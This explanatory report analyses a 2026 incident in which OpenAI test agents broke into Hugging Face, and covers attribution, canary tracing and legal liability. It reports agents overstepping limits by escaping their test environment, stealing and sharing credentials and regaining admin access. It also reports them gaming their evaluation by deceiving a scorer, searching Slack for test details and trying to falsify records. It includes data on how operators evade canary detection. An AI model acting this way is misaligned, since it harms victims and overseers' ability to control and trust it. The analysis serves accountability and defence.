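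Cotra's route requires more than faulty set-ups. Agents that tried to fool a scorer for a few days would also have to start deceiving the people who run them, and continue for months. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have done so if they had been focused on people. That is plausible, since an agent that expects a human reviewer to fail it has the same reason to deceive the reviewer as the July agents had to deceive the scorer. Catching agents hiding from their own operators during routine work would be stronger evidence for Cotra's view than another break-in, even a larger one.

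## Tracing an attack that no human planned

Attribution is the security term for working out who carried out an intrusion. When AI agents carried it out, attribution covers three questions: which agent acted, who was running it, and who is to blame. An investigator can answer one without the others. The agent that opened the first way into Hugging Face called itself 38148c, and OpenAI was running it, but these facts don't determine how much blame OpenAI deserves. Tracing means identifying the agent and its operator. Identifying the operator is usually more urgent, because the operator can shut the agent down.

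### The usual clues

Chocron and colleagues describe how investigators combine platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders to trace an attack to a person or company. Investigators also compare the intruder's methods with those of known groups and ask who would have wanted the stolen data. All these clues are weaker when an agent has chosen the victim.

The agents at Hugging Face did not rent servers, which would have left payment records. They worked through strangers' exposed accounts, a Modal customer's application and free web services, so the trail led first to people who had no part in the attack. Human criminals also hide behind other people's machines, but they usually have a server or bank account of their own.

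An attacker's methods help investigators identify a human group because groups have habits, such as favourite tools and working hours. But thousands of customers can run copies of the same AI model, and the copies will share habits, so a distinctive style identifies the model at best. Hugging Face thought the attacker's software was built on a harness for security research, but could not even tell whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Most of the agents were in fact running on a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use.

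Motive is the most misleading clue. Nobody gained from this theft, including OpenAI, even though stolen source code and credentials suggest a competitor, a government or an extortionist. Asking what task the stolen material would help to finish is more useful. The agents copied files from a security benchmark. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, they also searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation. An investigator could have guessed from this that the intruder was taking a test. That would have narrowed the search to organisations that test advanced models, though several of them may use the same benchmark.

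### How OpenAI found its own agents

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after shutting the agents out. By then it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff linked this to an ExploitGym run and saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*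 that this was how OpenAI discovered its own role. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

The matching credentials were not conclusive alone, since two intruders can steal the same password. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an internal OpenAI server, though someone could have broken into OpenAI and attacked from there. Together with OpenAI's records of what its agents had done, the three matches left little doubt that the agents were responsible.

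If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was behind the attack, OpenAI would probably have said no and believed it. An investigator can learn from a human suspect's denial because the suspect knows the truth and may reveal it by accident, but an operator that has not searched its logs does not know the truth. Its confession would also be weak evidence, since a company that knows its agents have misbehaved somewhere could wrongly assume that they were behind this attack. Investigators would do better to give an operator something specific to look for. The two companies did this by luck, because OpenAI was trying to warn Hugging Face about the credentials.

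Other organisations waited longer to find out. The founders of a startup called Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. They searched public records and found chains of shortened web links in which agents had stored pieces of code. They and their colleagues followed the chains and reassembled more than 80,000 of the agents' programs and messages. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence but had not known about this set of links, which had been public for over two months.

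### Searching the model company's logs

Chocron and colleagues say such attacks are hard to trace because the evidence is split between two parties. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account is behind it. The company hosting the model records every call and the account that made it, but cannot tell which session reached the victim. They propose linking the two sets of evidence with a canary, a distinctive signal planted where the agent will read it.

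Suppose an agent keeps returning to the county archive's website. An authorised body, such as a police unit, puts an invented reference code on a page the agent is likely to open and records when the agent opens it. The authorised body then sends the code and a narrow time window to the companies that host models, and each company searches its own logs. A company that finds the code can identify the account, then warn the operator, suspend the account or respond to a court order.

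This worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade it. The search recovered every code the researchers put into simulated conversations and practice hacking exercises. On ordinary web pages, the difficulty was getting the code to the model, because many agents run software that strips or summarises a page before the model reads it. Codes in visible text survived this better than codes in hidden parts of the page.

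A malicious operator can defeat a code by rewriting everything before the model reads it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals based on meaning, such as a caller's mood or a web page's purpose and layout. The authority secretly picks *k* properties from a list of *n* and works them into the content. The hosting company then reports any session in which its detector finds at least *m* of the *k*. In the conversation tests, *n* was 30, so with *k* = 5 there were 142,506 possible selections. With *m* = 3, an operator who knew the list but not the selection would have to remove 28 of the 30 properties to be certain of escaping. Removing them also takes away information the agent may need.

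| Setting (*k* = 5) | *m* | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after rewriting every listed property | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An informed operator can evidently evade detection in conversation most of the time. Because of false matches, signals of this kind produce a list of suspects for someone to check. If 10,000 unrelated web sessions were active during the time window, a false-match rate of 10.6% would flag about 1,060 of them. A stricter setting, requiring six properties out of seven, would flag about 23, but it found only 76.7% of the marked pages. The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may also be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked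 ones.

This method is mostly easier to use on agents that select their own targets, because an operator who has set a harmless task has no reason to filter out reference codes. The agent might try to hide what it did, but the hosting company records the code when the model reads it. OpenAI found that its agents' attempts to falsify their records never changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

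It is less clear whether the method would have helped Hugging Face. The attack was over within days, which left little time to plant a canary. However, any long and unusual passage that an agent has read can serve as one, so Hugging Face might have sent out part of a file that its servers had already given the agents. A more serious obstacle is that the method relies on the hosting company to search honestly. Here that company was also the operator, so it would have had a reason not to look very hard for evidence against itself. Its agents were running in a research environment, so a search of customer accounts alone would have missed them. The search would have to include internal tests and training, and preferably someone independent would check it.

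### One agent or seven hundred

Identifying OpenAI does not establish which agent acted. Hugging Face's disclosure described a single agent system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* refers to one model in its headline and a combination of models in its text. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports roughly 700 agents. The three sources are counting, respectively, the attacking system, the models behind it and the running copies of those models.

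Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need. Thin identity connects an AI's action to the human or organisation it was acting for. Thick identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can give each one its own incentives. Thin identity was enough to find the operator in the Hugging Face case, since all 700 agents could be traced to OpenAI.

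Tracing the attack would be harder in the story of the householder whose assistant improved the internet connection by using the neighbours' networks. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-weight agents, which no longer exist when the FBI arrives. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approves one of the connections, and nobody admits to running it. One household request has set off work by agents that may be run by several different operators.

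Agents are hard to count even when their operator is known. Copies can start with the same memory and then diverge, and an agent can continue its work after someone has replaced its model. OpenAI faced this problem on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to an internal service. The intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued although both the agents and the model had changed. OpenAI later shut down the whole family of research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack, then found and stopped another version six days after it had reported the family shut down.

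Arbel and colleagues propose that AI systems act through an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AIs run and identifiable humans own. Its acts would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate, which could be traced to the owners. They expect thick identity to follow from self-interest. The corporation would hold the money and computing power that its AIs need, so the AIs in charge would share control only with others that had the same goals. AIs that chose these partners badly would lose their resources.

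This could work well for agents that sign contracts or buy things, because the other side can insist on a certificate. But an agent with a stolen password can log in to a server without showing one. Arbel and colleagues suggest making the system compulsory at choke points such as access to computing power, which would at least link more agents to an owner. The prediction about careful sharing is more doubtful. The agents at OpenAI gave credentials to hundreds of others they knew only from a message board, although the agents sharing them had no property of their own to lose.

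### Identifying agents without identifying everyone

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving agents unique identifiers, with credentials that are limited in scope and time and cannot be passed on. Anyone dealing with an agent could check its identity, and investigators could trace its actions afterwards. Developers would vouch for the model, and the agent would carry proof of who had authorised it and for what. Credentials that agents could not share would have made the attack on Hugging Face harder. But they would have to replace ordinary passwords and tokens, which an agent can use even if they belong to someone else.

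Someone who sends an agent to research an illness may not want every website to read an identifier that reveals who is asking. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system meant to hide the owner's identity from websites. One government agency holds the owner's verified identity and another holds the link between the agent and a pseudonym. Websites see neither, and an authority that wants the owner's name has to compel both agencies.

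People involved in building the system wrote the paper before the planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no evidence of how well the system works. They acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. Services can also choose to accept agents without identification, and an agent looking for a way in could go to one of those. Searching logs after an incident seems a better compromise, because it exposes fewer people who have done nothing wrong. But it requires companies to keep records of what people ask their agents, and it needs strict limits on who can request a search.

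When people run open-weight models on their own machines, no hosting company has logs to search. Restricting these models would make tracing easier, but it could also hurt victims, who may need them to investigate. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains that the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 instead.

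A successful search can also lead to the wrong person. Swarm traces reports that the agents tried to query other language models through Hugging Face's own services. If an agent does this with a stolen account, the second model's log will show the account's owner, who is another victim. An official identifier can also mislead, because the registered owner may be a front for someone else, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Investigators should therefore look for evidence that the account holder set the task, such as the instructions and the agent's transcripts. OpenAI had both for ExploitGym, but the owner of a stolen account would normally have neither.

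## Blame and criminal law

Transcripts can show which company ran an agent and what task it was given, but they may not settle whether anyone is to blame for what the agent did. Some philosophers argue that often nobody is. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer can neither predict nor control. According to Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias thought society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons and concluded that using them would be wrong.

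Applied to the agent that breaks into the county archive for a flood survey, the argument goes like this:

1. People are to blame for a harmful act only if they could control it and foresee it.
2. No human controlled or foresaw the break-in.
3. A machine cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody is to blame for the break-in.

Whether a laboratory is to blame for an attack by its agents depends largely on what it had to foresee. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian is to blame because he knew that driving drunk might hurt someone, even if he didn't know whom. By the same standard, a laboratory doesn't need to know which company its agents will attack. Before 2026, a laboratory could perhaps have said that it had no reason to expect an attack on anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI have since disclosed such attacks, and each disclosure makes it harder for the next laboratory to claim that its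 own incident was unexpected.

The employee who asked for the flood survey may have read the same news, but an employee can't inspect the agent's training or containment, and presumably most requests like this one cause no harm. Disclosure therefore mainly increases the blame on people who can reduce the risk.

Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who builds the best available safeguards into a hacking agent. Someone later gives the agent a more capable model, which gets past the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. Blaming the toolmaker would mean judging an old decision by knowledge that did not exist at the time. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed making everyone who causally contributed to a harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Someone would then be responsible for harms like this one, but responsibility would no longer depend on fault.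 That may be acceptable when deciding who should repair the damage, but it is a poor basis for punishment.

Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim that humans lack control. He argues that commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do without directing every movement, just as they can for what their subordinates do. The operator of an agent similarly decides whether it runs, what it can reach and when it stops. OpenAI's staff, for example, could have stopped the ExploitGym run after the alert on 27 June. An agent that ignores its instructions is harder to command than a soldier, but that gives its operator more reason to be careful about starting it.

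Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard regards responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of entities, including machines. People can correct or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but this is more like repairing a faulty brake than blaming a driver, and it would probably not satisfy a victim who wants someone to answer for the break-in.

The gap therefore looks fairly narrow. It covers harms that nobody could reasonably have expected, and in those cases it may be right to say that nobody is to blame, as it is after a freak storm. However, a laboratory can be to blame for starting a dangerous test without being guilty of hacking.

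### Whom people blame

Ordinary people are quite willing to blame an AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with UK and US participants. In each story, hacked bank accounts led to financial losses. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the outcome, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. Each party had its own scales, so participants could blame all of them heavily.

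One experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| What happened in the story | User: cause | AI: cause | User: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money; the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

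In the story where the user only asks for money, which is close to a case of self-selection, participants blamed the AI much more than the user. The causal ratings depended on who had decided to hack, and whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference.

People judged humans and machines differently, though. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack, blame for the human rose to about 94. Blame for the AI was about 25, half of what a human received for the same harmless request.

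Another experiment added the company that had developed the AI. In the misuse story, the company had found in testing that its system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the story with the harmless request, the company had skipped the tests, and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated the company a strong cause about equally in both stories. Adding the company lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

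Carro and Lagnado point out that people still held the developer responsible when the AI had played the main part, which is in tension with the responsibility gap. But the developer had behaved badly in both stories, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a careful one. It also measures what people think about blame, and the philosophical argument could be a valid criticism of those views.

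The last experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell to 28, from 50 in the earlier version, although the user had done the same thing in both. A defence lawyer might reduce the blame on a user by describing the AI this way. Jurors may well share these intuitions and put the most blame on a party that a court cannot convict.

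### Whose mind counts

Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). People act intentionally when they aim at a result, knowingly when they are aware of the relevant facts, and recklessly when they unreasonably take a risk they know about. Someone who fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed is only negligent, which is rarely enough for conviction for a serious crime.

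The main computer-crime laws in the US and the UK are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Their central offences require these states of mind:

| Offence | About the access | About the damage |
|---|---|---|
| US: obtaining information through unauthorised access | Intention | Nothing |
| US: damaging a computer through unauthorised access | Intention | Recklessness |
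| UK, section 1: unauthorised access | Intention, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Nothing |
| UK, section 3: impairing a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness |

To charge someone over the flood survey, a US prosecutor would have to show that the person intentionally accessed the archive's server without authorisation and obtained information from it. The agent accessed the server, but it is not a person in law, so its reasoning cannot count as the required intention, even if it wrote that it had no permission. The employee intended only to receive a document, the IT department that runs the agent intended to save staff time, and the developer intended to sell a useful product. Under a 2022 policy, federal prosecutors must also be able to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, but nobody at the housing association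 knew that the page had a login.

If the agent also corrupted the archive's catalogue, the prosecutor could consider the offence of recklessly causing damage. An operator who had ignored earlier warnings might well be reckless. But this offence also requires intentional unauthorised access, so the case fails for the same reason. Copying a file would not normally count as damage, because the Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems.

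A prosecutor would have a slightly stronger case under section 1 of the British Act. The first element of the offence is causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to data, which the employee did by asking the agent for the survey. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so it doesn't matter that no human chose the archive. But the intended access must have been unauthorised, and the person must have known this at the time. The employee expected the agent to find the survey legitimately, so there is no offence. Section 3 covers reckless impairment of a computer, but it too requires knowledge that the act was unauthorised.

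Both laws therefore accept recklessness about damage but not about access. An operator who thinks "the agent may well break in somewhere, but I need the answer" is reckless about access, and on a plain reading commits none of these offences. This seems merely to reflect the laws' age, since their drafters had in mind people who break into computers themselves and normally know they are doing it.

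In some cases, courts can get round this problem by treating people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. An operator who switches off an agent's logs to avoid learning about break-ins therefore takes a legal risk. A user who approves a plan to guess the archive's password has the necessary intention and knowledge. The case is harder when a user discovers halfway through that the agent is guessing passwords and lets it carry on.

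In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because a person who accidentally creates a danger and then realises it must take reasonable steps to deal with it. A court might reason similarly about a user who lets the agent carry on. But section 1 requires knowledge at the time the person sets the computer to work, while recklessness is enough for arson. The prosecutor would have to argue that leaving the agent running counts as continuing to set the computer to work.

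An English jury may find that someone intended a result if it was virtually certain and the person knew this. A laboratory that runs enough hacking tests is almost certain to cause at least one break-in, but a court would probably look at each run separately, where a break-in is very improbable. Counting all the runs together would imply that a car manufacturer that sells a million cars intends the fatal crashes that some of them will have, which seems absurd.

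### Using someone else's guilty mind

Criminal law sometimes connects one party's act with another's state of mind. Krook cites the old English case of Saunders and Archer, in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Since the wife knew nothing of the poison, the law treated her as an innocent agent, and a court convicted Saunders of murder.

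This principle works well against a criminal who orders an AI agent to rob a bank, because the person behind the agent has a guilty mind. It works less well in the flood-survey case, where that person is an employee who wanted a flood survey and had no criminal intent.

Saunders had meant to kill his wife, not the child. In such cases, courts use the doctrine of transferred intent, which applies a person's intention to harm one victim to the victim they actually harmed. But the doctrine requires a criminal intention, and the employee never intended to harm anyone. An evaluator running a capture-the-flag exercise does intend a break-in, but only into a machine that the evaluator is entitled to attack. That intention is not criminal, so a prosecutor cannot transfer it to the real company that the agent enters instead.

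A company may be hard to convict even if its employees together know a great deal. Under UK law, Krook explains, a company traditionally has a guilty state of mind only if it can be found in the few directors and senior managers who represent the company's "controlling mind and will". The OpenAI employees who saw warning signs in May and June were an internal team and on-call responders. On the traditional view, their knowledge would not count as the company's unless it reached someone senior enough.

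US federal law is broader, because a company can be guilty of a crime that any employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. Some US courts have also combined what different employees knew. Even so, a prosecutor would have to find knowledge of an unauthorised intrusion somewhere in the company, and combining employees' knowledge wouldn't supply it if none of them knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

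### The AI criminal mastermind

Krook thinks criminal law needs reform, and considers both agents that act alone and agents that hire people. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through freelancing websites to register the company and hold its meetings. The user is horrified to discover this later. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the agent cannot be guilty of one. The hired workers are guilty only if they knew enough about the scheme, so there may be nobody to convict even though the crime is serious.

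Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear criminal liability in only one of the 20 outcomes, that of a user who deliberately orders a crime. Another ten depend on what someone knew or how careless they were, and in the other nine there is no liability. The gap in liability is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which Krook does not want to punish anyway, and because a crime can still be punished when only one of the people connected with it is guilty.

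Krook's analysis is also too severe in suggesting that a user who orders one crime is responsible for a further crime by the agent if the user foresaw it as possible. This relies on *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1985 case that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* in 2016. A jury may now treat foresight as evidence of intention, but not as a substitute for it. A criminal who orders an agent to attack one company and foresees that it might attack another is therefore harder to convict of the second attack than Krook suggests.

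Krook proposes that users and hired workers face strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of a guilty mind, for risks that have become common knowledge. Deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards would be a crime. Developers would face strict liability for risks to society as a whole, much as chemical companies do for some kinds of pollution.

The proposal for users is the hardest to defend. Once enough people had heard that agents sometimes break into websites, it could make an employee a criminal for asking an agent for a flood survey. A chemical company can inspect its tanks, but Krook accepts that misalignment may be too sporadic for users to know that their agent is dangerous. A ban on bypassing safeguards would catch some criminals, but it could also catch researchers. In the cases from 2026, safeguards were usually missing because the developer or evaluator had left them out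 for a test.

Krook's more promising idea comes from Australian law, under which a company's systems, policies and practices can reveal its state of mind. A prosecutor could point to the combined decisions OpenAI made before the intrusion, without having to find one person who intended the result. But this evidence suggests recklessness at most, so it would lead to a conviction only if legislators also created an offence of recklessly causing unauthorised access.

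Such an offence would apply to the right people, since laboratories know more about the risk than anyone else. The main argument against it is that a company that could face prosecution would have a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic, for instance, found its incidents by searching its own records. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving a defence to companies that took reasonable precautions and reported an incident promptly.

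Krook rejects punishing the agents themselves. If a court shut down one copy of a model, the user could start another. Withdrawing the whole model would also punish copies that had done nothing. Withdrawing a dangerous model can still make sense as a safety measure, which doesn't require a conviction.

### What the authorities did

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The public official action that followed was mostly civil or political. By early December 2026, no prosecutor had announced charges over the intrusion or a decision not to bring any.

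In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, as Stan reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena for OpenAI's documents. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Earlier that month, Alabama had joined a letter demanding that OpenAI stop the tests behind the intrusion until it could show that it could run them safely.

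On 9 September, US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless". This is a political judgement, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove which risks particular people had recognised.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about safety. It does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in, which may partly explain why it brought a civil case.

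According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly reporting 27 incidents. The higher number could be strong evidence of foresight, but only to the extent that those incidents happened before the July attack. The complaint also says OpenAI answered a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents.

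OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company also said that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its complaint about being singled out is reasonable, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because if every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had too.

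California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The difference would be crucial in a criminal court, because someone who saw the signs, understood them and let the test continue may have been reckless, and may even have known that agents were entering other people's systems, whereas someone who missed the signs was at most negligent. The company's internal messages from those weeks would probably be the best evidence of which happened.

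## Civil liability: who pays the victim

A company that an agent breaks into usually has no contract with the agent's user, operator or developer. Often it has no physical damage either, because the agent only read or copied its files. But it still has to pay to find out what happened and make its systems safe again.

Suppose a small surveying company, not the county archive, holds the old flood survey and sells copies. The housing association's agent breaks into the company's server and copies the survey. The company spends £50,000 on investigators and new security and loses £30,000 of business while its systems are offline. Investigators have traced the agent, so the company knows whom it could sue: the employee who wanted the survey, the housing association that ran the agent, or the AI company that developed it. It would have to sue in tort, the branch of law that deals with wrongs between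 people who may have no contract.

### Negligence

Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* notes that negligence often becomes the main ground of dispute when there is no contract. The surveying company would have to show that a defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

People can owe a legal duty to strangers. In the English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers took young offenders to an island for training and went to bed. The boys tried to escape by boat and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe a duty to the yacht's owners, because it was foreseeable that boys stuck on an island would take a boat. A laboratory whose agents escape a test environment is in a similar position. But a court might hesitate to recognise a duty to everyone an agent could reach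 on the internet, since that is almost anyone, and only a few yachts were moored near the island.

As with blame, the developer need not have foreseen which company its agent would enter, because courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this broad approach can establish a duty but thinks it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

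The laboratory and the employee do differ at the next step, which is deciding whether each took reasonable care. In a 1947 case, the US judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. At Anthropic's early rate of six affected runs in 141,006, a laboratory running 100,000 similar tests would expect about 4.3 affected runs. If each cost a victim £80,000, the expected loss would be about £340,000, and the laboratory should take any precaution that would prevent that loss for less. The employee makes only one request, so even at the same rate, which is probably much too high for a document search, the expected loss is £3.40. That would not justify spending an hour checking the agent's work.

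The housing association falls somewhere in between. It may have been careless if it let the agent run any command when a search tool would have been enough, or if it ignored an alert.

Without the developer's internal records, it could be difficult to prove that the developer was careless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. A break-in may also suggest fault, but it is less clear what a careful developer would have done to prevent it, because standards for testing and containing agents are still evolving.

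The surveying company's biggest problem is probably that its loss could count as pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or damage to the claimant's property. Courts are reluctant to compensate this kind of loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable to a factory. The court awarded £368 for metal damaged by the power cut and £400 for lost profit on it, but nothing for the £1,767 that the factory would have earned from four more batches. The agent copied the survey without changing anything, so a court could treat the whole £80,000 like the lost earnings from those four batches. The claim might be stronger if the agent had wiped the company's disks.

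California, where several of the large AI companies are based, has a similar rule. In 2019 its Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove people out of the area. Such rules exist mainly because financial losses can spread to an unlimited number of people. That reason is weaker when an agent has picked out one company and entered its server, since that company is easy to identify and the cost of its investigation is fairly definite. A court could reasonably make an exception, but the surveying company would take a risk by relying on one.

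A failed attack is even harder to sue over, because negligence without damage does not give anyone a claim. A claimant could cite the disabled safeguards and open internet access in AISI's exercise as evidence of carelessness, but Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI knew of no resulting harm.

### If the agent were an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, points out that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face.

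An employer is not liable for an employee who is on "a frolic of his own", a phrase from an 1834 case about a servant driving his master's cart. An employee can break the employer's rules without being on a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus, which his company had forbidden, but the company still had to pay because he was trying to win it passengers. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published colleagues' payroll data out of spite.

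The flood-survey agent is much more like the bus driver, because it broke in to get what its user wanted. Any agent that selects its own target does so to further its task, so an employer would usually be liable if a human employee did the same.

Yao's approach could lead to a different result. Yao compares "autonomous drift", in which an agent changes its plan without checking with the user, to a frolic. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the user had accepted this way of reaching the goal. That question is sensible when the user is harmed, but it is less fair to the surveying company, which would lose its claim because the employee had not known about the break-in.

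At present the company could not use vicarious liability. Under US and English law, an agent in the legal sense must be a person, and a computer program isn't one. A program also has no legal duties to breach, so it commits no wrong for which an employer could be liable. Even if courts dropped these requirements, they would have to decide who the employer was. Krook notes that an ordinary agency relationship has two parties, whereas an AI agent also has a developer that limits what it can do. The housing association gave the agent its work, but the developer's training strongly influenced how the agent did it.

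### Dangerous activities and animals

Some activities carry strict liability: whoever engages in them must pay for the harm they cause, even after taking every reasonable precaution. In the United States, this applies to activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when done with reasonable care. Porcaro argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* for putting advanced AI in this class. Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

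The evidence from 2026 suggests treating products and tests differently. OpenAI's product instructions and harness greatly reduced break-ins in its own test, so reasonable care seems to make a large difference to how agents like the housing association's behave. Strict liability is better suited to running thousands of hacking agents without the usual safeguards, which is risky and rare. But the US rule for dangerous activities generally covers only physical harm, so the surveying company would again have no claim.

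The law on animals offers another comparison. The owner of a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, while the owner of a dog is traditionally strictly liable only if the dog had already shown that it was dangerous. A developer that has seen its model break into other people's systems resembles the owner of a dog with a history of biting. Cattle, which wander into a neighbour's field because they want something there, may be an even closer comparison. Their owner has to pay for the damage to the neighbour's land and crops even if the fence was sound. Like the rule on dangerous activities, though, these rules protect bodies and physical property.

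A court may soon have to consider strict liability for AI in a different setting. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's dangers to the public, and its claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Defective products

Product liability falls mainly on the developer. In many US states, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer, and bystanders can bring claims as well as buyers. If the developer had sold the housing association an agent without the instructions that sharply reduced break-ins in OpenAI's test, the surveying company could cite those instructions as the reasonable alternative design.

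Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing law can deal with most such cases after some adjustment. For example, courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Herbosch also compares the difficulty of proving causation to the same problem in medical malpractice cases, where courts already deal with uncertainty about whether better treatment would have helped. But US product liability normally excludes pure economic loss, and courts still disagree about when software counts as a product. Product liability also fits the laboratory incidents poorly, because OpenAI had not sold its research model to anyone.

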